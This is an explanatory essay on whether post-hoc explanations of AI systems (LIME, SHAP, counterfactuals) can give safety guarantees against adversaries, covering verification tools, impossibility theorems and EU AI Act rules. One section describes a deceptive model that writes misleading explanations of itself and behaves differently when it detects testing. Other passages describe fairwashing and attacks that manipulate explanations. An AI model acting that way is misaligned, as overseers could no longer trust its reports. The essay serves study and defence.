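# Can explanations of AI systems provide safety guarantees against an adversary?

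## Explanations, guarantees and adversaries

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced its output. The need for it grew as models became larger. A person can trace how a small linear regression gets from input to output, but nobody can do that with a deep neural network, whose output depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Hospitals, lenders, courts and aviation authorities still want reasons for a system's outputs, and developers often offer explanations as part of their argument that the system is safe.

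How far an explanation can be relied on depends on whether someone wants it to fail. In *AI safety*, a survey that counted publications in the field up to 2019, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that interpretability and explainability drove the field's growth more than any other topic. Yet they considered the long-term use of these approaches for safety unclear, because they "lack guarantees for adversarial schemes". A person or system can generate explanations that are plausible, incorrect and harmful. They spend only a few sentences on this and offer no theorem or experiment. They also leave open how far an explanation can be from the true one and still be believed. Their claim is therefore a conjecture about a whole family of methods, and it could hold for only some of them.

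### What counts as an explanation

Juric and colleagues complained that researchers had no agreed notion of an explanation and mostly appealed to intuition. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a deliberately broad definition. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or to the process behind it. The definition does not require an explanation to be correct. The paper treats correctness as a separate principle, explanation accuracy, and distinguishes it from decision accuracy, since a system can make the right decision but explain it wrongly, or make the wrong decision but explain it correctly.

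An *inherently interpretable model*, such as a decision tree of five questions, is simple enough that a person can read its rules directly. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from what the model does. Interpretability depends on size, though. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, point out that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, becomes harder to explain with each added tree, and that many researchers who use one turn to a separate explanation method.

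Such a method yields a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a decision that a separate procedure produces after the model has made it. Often the procedure needs no access to the model's internals. LIME, one of the best-known, runs the model on many altered versions of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. This is a *feature attribution*, meaning that each input feature gets a number for its influence on the one decision. SHAP, another common method, uses game theory to calculate its numbers, treating the features as players and dividing the model's output among them as a payoff.

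LIME's basic output is a *local* explanation, which covers one decision. A *global* explanation covers the whole model, for example with a short set of rules that imitates a large network. Safety claims tend to contain words like "never", but even a perfect local explanation covers only one input, such as a single applicant or image, unless it comes with a statement about other inputs.

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model works and *plausible* if it convinces its reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. A language model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, where option A meant implausible and option B meant plausible. It chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's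 skill could well take one. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant implausible, and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, and midfielders like Silva do not.

Each answer comes with a reason that seems sensible on its own. But the verdict changed when the labels were swapped, so facts about football had not settled it. One pair of answers might be chance, but Agarwal and colleagues also describe a systematic test. Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer always came first, and the models shifted towards wrong answers on other questions and adapted their explanations to match. These models are now old, and the example illustrates the definitions better than it measures what current systems do.

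*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows that faithfulness isn't enough. It considers text classifiers with two stages: a selector picks out some words of a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation by the usual standard, because the predictor had no other input. Yet the selector can encode the label in its choice of words, for example by picking words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The predictor then relies on this pattern and ignores what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

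To test whether real systems could use such a code, they trained another classifier to predict a system's output from only the positions of the selected words. On one set of film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one system, against 50% by chance. On a set of news articles with four topics, it was right 41% of the time, against 25% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the code, but the results leave that possibility open. Nobody was trying to cheat here, and ordinary training can produce such a code by itself.

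### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee has four parts. For a network that advises a drone on how to avoid other aircraft, the *property* might be that it never advises a turn towards another aircraft. The *set of cases* might be all encounters within a certain range of distances, angles and speeds. The *quantifier* is either "every case in the set" or "at least a given share of them". The *assumptions* are whatever else has to be true, for instance that the sensors report the correct distance and that the drone carries the same network the engineers analysed.

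In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $S$ the set of cases and $P$ the property. A *worst-case guarantee* is a proof that

$$\text{for all } x \in S:\; P(x, f(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

A probabilistic guarantee replaces the set with a distribution $D$ from which the inputs come, and allows a failure rate $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,P(x, f(x))\,] \;\ge\; 1 - \delta.$$

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, compares worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. Worst-case guarantees give strong assurance, but they are hard to obtain for large systems and require assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they can miss rare events and rely on an assumption about the distribution of inputs that may not hold in practice.

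That assumption fails most clearly when there is an adversary. Suppose a model gets 9,990 of 10,000 test inputs right. It is 99.9% accurate, and it will get about a thousand of the next million similar inputs wrong. Even if an adversary only draws inputs at random from the same source, the chance of finding at least one failure in $n$ tries is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 63% after a thousand tries and 95% after three thousand. The adversary can then submit that failure repeatedly, and the model's accuracy on those submissions is zero. The 99.9% figure is still correct for the test distribution, but the adversary doesn't have to follow that distribution.

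Passing every test would not provide a guarantee either. Zero errors in 10,000 random tests support, at 95% confidence, an error rate below roughly 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million. Testing every case is impossible even for small inputs. If an attacker can change each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image by at most one shade, there are up to $3^{784}$ variants, a number with 375 digits.

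A *verification tool* is a program that checks such a set as a whole. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each tool takes a network, a property and a time limit. The property has a pre-condition, which defines a region of inputs, and a post-condition on the outputs in that region. A typical property is local robustness, which requires the network to keep the same label for every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given image. The tool looks for an input that meets the pre-condition and breaks the post-condition. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, it reports that the property holds. If it stops or runs out of time before doing either, the result is undecided. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, calculates bounds on the network's outputs across the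 region, and divides the problem into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose to decide it.

The competition's scoring reflects the need for such tools to give up rather than answer wrongly. A correct answer earns 10 points, giving up earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Many of the tools reason about exact real numbers, while a computer runs the network with rounding. A proof about the mathematical network therefore carries over to the installed one only if rounding does not affect whether the property holds. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, but they concede that very close to the boundary the verdict can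 still depend on the software that runs the network.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in an introductory brief that modern machine learning has nothing like the safety guarantees of control engineering. That is a fair description of large systems in the open world, but it is too sweeping for particular networks and precisely stated properties, because verification tools do return proofs for these. Such a proof guarantees that a property holds but doesn't give a reason that a person could follow, whereas a LIME attribution offers an explanation with no guarantee.

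### Three adversaries

The *explainer* supplies an explanation of a decision, and the *checker* uses it to accept or reject that decision. When their interests are opposed, Bordt and colleagues call the setting adversarial rather than cooperative. There are three possible adversaries, and they differ in what they can change.

The *input attacker* chooses what goes into the model but cannot alter the model or the explanation method. This attacker can cause wrong decisions and can also manipulate explanations. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that a small change to an input can leave the prediction the same but greatly change the post-hoc explanation. A worst-case guarantee holds against this attacker for every input in the set it covers, so the attacker can only get around it by using an input outside that set. *Science of Safe AI* similarly criticizes robustness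 research on images for dealing mostly with small, mathematically convenient changes to pixels, when practical disturbances include rain, fog and objects that somebody has altered.

The *dishonest provider* builds the model or supplies its explanations, and wants to pass an audit. He can choose the model, the explanation method, its settings, and which explanations others see. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys the known attacks on explanations, including fairwashing, in which a provider uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair. A provider can also violate the assumptions of a true guarantee by showing the auditor one network and running another. A theorem about the first network doesn't help in that case, so the auditor needs some way to establish that the two are the same.

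The third adversary is the AI system itself. A *deceptive model* controls its own outputs, including any explanation it writes of its behaviour, and may behave differently when it detects signs of testing. It can't choose its inputs or rewrite the checker's procedure unless someone gives it the means. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, considers this problem for future systems too capable for people to understand. It says that cooperative systems would at worst tell people comforting fairytales, but that if people relied on explainability alone, adversarial systems could gain without limit at human expense. It recommends using explainability as one part of a portfolio of safety measures. The claim about unlimited gain rests on imagined capabilities, with no model or measurement behind it, but it identifies the hardest case, in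 which the explainer knows more than the checker and has a motive to deceive.

A worst-case proof about a finished network doesn't depend on how the network came to be the way it is. It establishes that a property holds for every input in a set, whether the network is the result of bad luck in training, a provider's design, or training data that an outsider poisoned. The proof doesn't cover other properties or inputs outside the set.

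### How an explanation could support a safety claim

Explanations can be connected to guarantees in two ways. In the first, the explanation is itself a provable worst-case statement about the model. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who earns more than 50,000 and has never defaulted, and also approves some other applicants under more complicated rules. For an applicant who meets both conditions, "income above 50,000, no defaults" is a *sufficient explanation*, meaning a set of feature values that determines the output regardless of the other features. It explains why this applicant was approved and guarantees that every other applicant who meets both conditions will be approved too. Someone who has a proof of this can check it without trusting whoever supplied it. The guarantee covers only the model's output. It doesn't establish that approving all these people is a good idea, so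 calling the output safe takes a further argument.

The second connection concerns the states of a system over time. Engineers who design controllers for aircraft or robots define a set of safe states, such as all positions in which a quadrotor is clear of the ceiling, and then prove that a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. An explanation may help by revealing what the controller responds to, and so where the boundary of safe operation lies, or which assumption about the surroundings the proof needs. The guarantee itself comes from the proof, or from a component such as a shield that blocks actions whose calculated risk is too high.

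Neither connection defines explainability, and the standard definitions are quite different. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines it in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* as a capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how an application produces its results. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) defines it relative to an aspect of the system and a target group. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) treats it as the ability to describe a system to other systems or to humans. All three definitions concern information and its recipients, and none requires a proof, a set of cases or a boundary that the system must not cross.

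Phillips and colleagues come closest to an exception with their principle of "knowledge limits", by which an explainable system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. This seems to define a set of permitted states, but their detailed account is weaker and says that the system should identify and declare the cases it can't handle. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple would report that it finds no bird. A confidence threshold is also weak protection against an input attacker, who can look for inputs on which the model is wrong and confident. Phillips and colleagues say they know of little work on evaluating this principle.

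Other authors deliberately separate explanation from guarantee. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists explanation, empirical evidence and theoretical guarantees as separate tools, and calls guarantees the gold standard for the rare situations in which one can fully formalise both the problem and the solution. CSET and Juric and colleagues both class staying within safe limits as robustness and being understandable to operators as assurance. *Science of Safe AI* links the two in the other direction, by making explainability part of one kind of safety. It counts the ability to communicate reasoning and limitations as part of safety with respect to people, so a model that is right for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. The two connections above are best taken as links between separate notions, which a particular method may or may not establish.

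Explanations can help people find faults in AI systems even if they provide no guarantees against an adversary. Baker and Xiang review cases where explainability helped people assess fairness, robustness and safety. These cases are some evidence of its value, though they seem insufficient to support the review's claim that explainability is the foundation of responsible AI. EASA lists several purposes of explainability, including finding errors in a model, exposing bias and locating the regions of input where the model performs poorly. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a developer can use highlighted words to tell whether a model misclassified a text because it relied on the wrong words or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. These two faults need different repairs.

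Explanations can help developers find faults without providing guarantees, because a suspected fault is easy to confirm. If an explanation suggests that a model for reading X-rays relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a developer can cover the label and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes, the fault is real, even if the explanation method is unreliable. An explanation that reveals nothing suspicious can't be checked this way. The model may be sound, the method may have missed a fault, or someone may have deliberately hidden one from it.

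## Why post-hoc explanations do not determine how a model decides

Most of the debate over post-hoc explanations concerns LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three run the trained model on inputs other than the one being explained. They choose different inputs and summarise the outputs differently, so they can give different explanations of the same decision.

### How the methods work

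Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to an AI system's outputs for many altered versions of an input. LIME makes these versions by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, and leaving out random parts. It weights each version by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ is a width the user sets, so versions closer to the original count for more in the fit. The simple model is linear, with coefficients for only a small number of parts.

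In one demonstration, a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism correctly classified 94% of held-out texts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is far from linear even close to the input, and that no set of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs as retro.

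SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Let $N$ be the set of features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

SHAP adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output from adding feature $i$, which gives that feature's Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution has three properties at once: the numbers add up to the difference between the output and a base value, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets a smaller number.

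The proof determines the formula but does not determine $v$. A model needs a value for every feature, so whoever defines $v$ must choose what replaces the unknown ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: a fixed reference value, a random draw from reference data, or values that are likely given the known features. The last two lead to the same Shapley values only if the features are independent.

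A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision, for example "you would have received the loan if your income had been 10,000 euros higher". A program finds it by searching for a nearby input on which the model decides differently. The user has to define "nearby", since there is no obvious way to compare a year of age with a euro of income. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a better result next time.

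### One decision, several correct explanations

Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. At the input (1,1), its output is 1. One way to measure the importance of $x_1$ is to set it to 0 and see whether the output changes. The output stays at 1 because $x_2$ is still 1, so the importance of $x_1$ is 0. By the same test, the importance of $x_2$ is also 0.

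Shapley values with the baseline (0,0) give a different answer. If $x_1$ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and if it joins second, it changes nothing:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets 1/2. Each feature is also a sufficient explanation by itself, because fixing either one at 1 forces the output. So, depending on the definition used, it is correct to say that $x_1$ has no importance, has half the importance, or is enough by itself to determine the output.

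The explanation depends on the settings as well as the method. With (0,1) as the baseline, both Shapley values fall to 0. If LIME runs the model once on each of the four possible inputs and uses straight-line distance, its coefficient for each feature is $q/(1+q)$, where $q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. This coefficient is close to 1/2 when the width $\sigma$ is large, 0.27 when $\sigma = 1$, and close to 0 when $\sigma$ is small.

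Different models can also share an explanation. The table compares the "or" model with one that outputs 1 only if both features are 1, again at the input (1,1).

| | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Importance on removing one feature | 0 each | 1 each |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Sufficient explanations | either feature alone | only both together |
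| Smallest counterfactual | change both | change either one |

A loan applicant who meets two criteria might want to know whether she would still get the loan if she met only one. She would if the model requires either criterion, but not if it requires both, yet her Shapley values are the same for both models.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. They considered questions about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether a higher income would raise this applicant's score or whether a watermark on this X-ray affects the diagnosis.

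The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The theorem also requires that part of the baseline lie outside the small neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last requirement.

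Now suppose a user sees only the attribution at one input and has to decide whether the model behaves in one specified way or another near that input. Her test's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

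A coin flip already achieves this, with 0.5 for each.

Suppose, for example, that a model scores applicants by income alone. It gives the baseline, an income of 20,000, a score of 0.2 and an applicant with 50,000 a score of 0.5, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.3. A model with these scores could give steadily higher scores as income rises, or its scores could reach 0.8 at 40,000 and then fall, in which case a pay rise would lower this applicant's score. Income gets the same positive attribution in both cases. The proof generalises this by constructing, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, a model with both.

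Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, which addresses the objection that ordinary training may never produce these worst-case models. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign with probability between 25% and 50%. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and found the true answers by varying one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually care about whole regions.

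With a dishonest provider the objection has less force anyway. He chooses the model, so the worst case is the one that matters.

The theorem's proof covers only complete and linear attribution methods, so Sarpong and Commey go too far in summarising it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Attributions still recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and the gradient correctly gives the effect of sufficiently small changes. Even then, a reader can misunderstand what the numbers mean. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to variables that have no statistical association with the outcome. For instance, a model might subtract a background reading from a measurement, and so use the background reading even though it predicts nothing by itself.

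Another possibility is to query the model many times. Suppose the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, and the question is whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when one feature changes by up to $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test with $n$ random queries that never raises a false alarm and detects the dependence with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

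For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries give a detection rate of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and the estimate for ten features is roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the limit $L$, which an auditor would have to establish without relying on the provider's word.

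*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing importance to groups of features. Group scores may help with correlated features, but they don't remove the ambiguity in the table above, because a single score for the pair $x_1, x_2$ would be 1 in both models.

### A provider who can choose the explanation

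Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this ambiguity makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the purposes lawmakers have in mind. They start from the interests of the people involved. A company that builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it wants its explanations to be as helpful as possible. A bank that rejects a loan application knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has reason to give her one she can't contest. But the explanation can help her challenge the bank or improve her next application only if it is true.

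They then argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. An explanation method uses only the geometry of the model and its data, such as slopes, neighbouring points and distances to the decision boundary. There are many reasonable ways to summarise that geometry, and nothing in it makes one summary the correct one. The provider can therefore produce a favourable explanation by choosing the method, its settings, the reference data or the model itself.

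Bordt and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on small public datasets. They trained a model on census data with 12 features, and it predicted whether a person earns more than \$50,000 with 87% accuracy. For the same prediction, SHAP gave a large weight to age, while the counterfactual method DiCE gave the largest weight to capital gains. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

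Changing the model had a similar effect. On the credit data, a boosted tree was 76% accurate and a logistic regression 74%, but for a typical person fewer than half of the tree's counterfactuals also worked for the regression. On diabetes records, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could still give different explanations for the same prediction. In a constructed example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

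On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations of a classifier were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, even though the first had 96% accuracy and the second 36%.

These experiments mostly illustrate individual people's cases and don't measure how often explanations disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a broader comparison by Krishna and colleagues, which covered six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order.

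Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things and therefore don't contradict each other. They say this is their point, because the provider decides which thing to measure. A regulator could take away some of this freedom by prescribing the method, settings and reference data in advance, but the provider would still choose the model, and the diabetes result suggests that this choice alone can change the explanation.

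The last part of the argument is about testing. An examiner who can query the model can check whether an explanation is consistent with it. To check a counterfactual, she only has to submit the altered application. But a bank with a hundred true counterfactuals can show her the harmless ones and leave out one that changes only the applicant's sex. With the same access, she can test the model for discrimination directly, on data she selects, and doesn't need the bank's explanation. Access to the source code and training data would let her check that the bank ran its explanation method properly, but not that its explanation is the correct one, because no single correct explanation exists.

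This seems right for an examiner with query access, but an applicant who receives one letter from her bank usually can't query anything. Queries also may not replace everything people want from explanations, and Bordt and colleagues say more research is needed on what an examiner can establish with them. Bordt and colleagues don't object to post-hoc explanations for debugging or scientific research, where everyone wants the same thing.

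### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

Bordt and colleagues conclude that where society is unwilling to give providers this much discretion, the only solution is to forbid black boxes, meaning models too complicated or too secret for outsiders to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already argued for inherently interpretable models in such cases. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model.

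An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while using different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

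COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- someone with more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for anyone else. These rules directly imply a worst-case guarantee that the model never predicts an arrest for a person aged 24 or over with at most three prior offences. This guarantee does not depend on a choice of baseline or width.

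Lundberg and Lee motivate SHAP by saying that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She suggests that a dataset usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough set of them probably contains a simple one. This conjecture is plausible and has good examples behind it, but it doesn't guarantee that any given task has an accurate simple model. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with learned prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay, and says they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can see which parts such a network matched, but the network still learns for itself what counts as similar.

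Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that nobody can follow a linear model in which thousands of features matter, even if they can see every weight. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies would struggle to profit from a rule anyone can copy. She thinks the consequences of a flawed decision justify the effort, and that only policy can solve the commercial problem.

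People may also game a published model. Rudin answers that a well-designed model rewards real improvement, so someone who raises their credit score should have become more creditworthy. This argument is weaker for fraud detection, where an input attacker may be able to change what the model measures while committing the same fraud.

If many simple models are equally accurate, as her conjecture allows, a dishonest provider can choose the one whose rules favour him, though those rules are at least open to challenge. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting.

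### What EU law requires

Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid using a black-box model whenever an interpretable model performs just as well. Her weaker proposal would make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when Bordt and colleagues criticised it, contains neither rule.

Article 13 of the adopted Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The draft had a similar duty, which Bordt and colleagues read as demanding transparency but not clearly demanding explanations. Article 86 (reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*) goes further and gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations"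 of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, with some exceptions, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right in Article 86 has exceptions under EU and national law, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and according to a legal commentary from AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect alongside it.

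The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postpones the main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86* places it in Chapter IX. This suggests that the right in Article 86 has applied since its original date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a deployer might argue that it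 has no effect yet.

The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), says that Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. But the article doesn't prescribe an explanation method or give the applicant a right to query the model. A bank could give her SHAP values computed against reference data it chose, and she would have no way to find out what other reference data would have shown.

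## Changing an explanation without changing the decision

A regulator could prescribe the explanation method, its settings and its reference data so that no provider can pick a favourable combination. An input attacker could still change the explanation by altering the input slightly, and a dishonest provider could do so by altering the model in ways that barely affect its decisions on real cases. Researchers demonstrated both attacks between 2017 and 2020 on models that are now old, but the causes they identified are not specific to those models.

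### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for imperceptible changes to a photograph that would alter the explanation but not the label. They used 512 images that a network classified correctly and tested three attribution methods. The simplest was the gradient, which scores each pixel by how fast the output changes as that pixel changes. The other two, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, compare the image with a reference input.

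Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes of the same size had a larger effect. In a photograph that the network correctly labelled a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three explanation methods to manipulate.

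They also attacked a method that explains a decision by identifying the training images that most influenced it. For a network that told roses from sunflowers, only two of the five most influential images, on average, stayed in the top five after a deliberate change to the input image. In one case the network became more confident that the image showed a sunflower, while the explanation now consisted of pink and red roses.

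Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation. They took random pairs of images and altered the first until its explanation resembled the second's, so a picture of a dog could receive the heatmap of a cat. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods. The network's classification never changed, and its output typically moved by about a thousandth.

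Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses the highlighted part of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy. The label "malignant" could be correct and the biopsy could still miss the tumour. A hospital that monitors only the model's labels and confidence would not notice anything wrong.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, tested three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. The explanation was a heatmap of how well each patch of the image matches a given text. They altered images from three datasets and compared the best-matching patches before and after. The score was the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so an unchanged heatmap would score 1. Scores were 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, depending on the version of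 CLIP. Images altered to mislead one version also changed the heatmaps of the others, with scores between 0.59 and 0.86.

These effects are moderate. If both sets contain the same number of patches, a score of 0.5 means two thirds of the top patches stayed the same, and 0.87 means 93% did. Babadi and Karimipour overstate the result when they conclude that attackers can manipulate these explanations arbitrarily.

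Their evidence that the predictions stayed the same is also weaker than it looks. No probability changed by more than 0.004 in the main experiment, but even smaller changes can flip the predicted label. Some of the ordinary attacks they ran did so without moving any probability by more than 0.0014. They report checking the label directly for two test cases, and it stayed the same in both.

### Why the explanation can turn so quickly

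Consider a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. At the input (1.001, 1), a small change to $x_1$ changes the output and a small change to $x_2$ does not, so the gradient assigns all the importance to $x_1$. Changing the input to (1, 1.001) moves each number by 0.001 and leaves the output at 1.001, but the gradient now assigns all the importance to $x_2$.

Both explanations are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own attacks, noting that the gradient accurately measures the network's sensitivity before and after the change, but the sensitivity itself differs. A better way of calculating gradients wouldn't help, because a true statement about one input may be false of a nearby one.

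Dombrowski and colleagues worked out how far the gradient can turn. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the output constant has to move along this surface. If the surface is nearly flat, the perpendicular direction hardly changes along the way, and if it bends sharply, the direction changes a lot. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at $p$, scaled to length 1, let $\kappa$ be the largest curvature of the surface nearby, and let $d(p,q)$ be the distance from $p$ to $q$ along the surface. Then

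$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \;\le\; \kappa \, d(p,q).$$

The change in the explanation is at most the curvature times the distance moved. For example, suppose the inputs with a certain output form a circle of radius 0.01, whose curvature is 1/0.01 = 100. The gradient is horizontal at the rightmost point, where the first feature gets all the importance, and vertical at the top, where the second feature gets it all. These points are about 0.016 apart along the circle, so an attacker can shift all the importance from the first feature to the second by moving the input that far. On a circle of radius 10, the attacker would have to move it almost 16.

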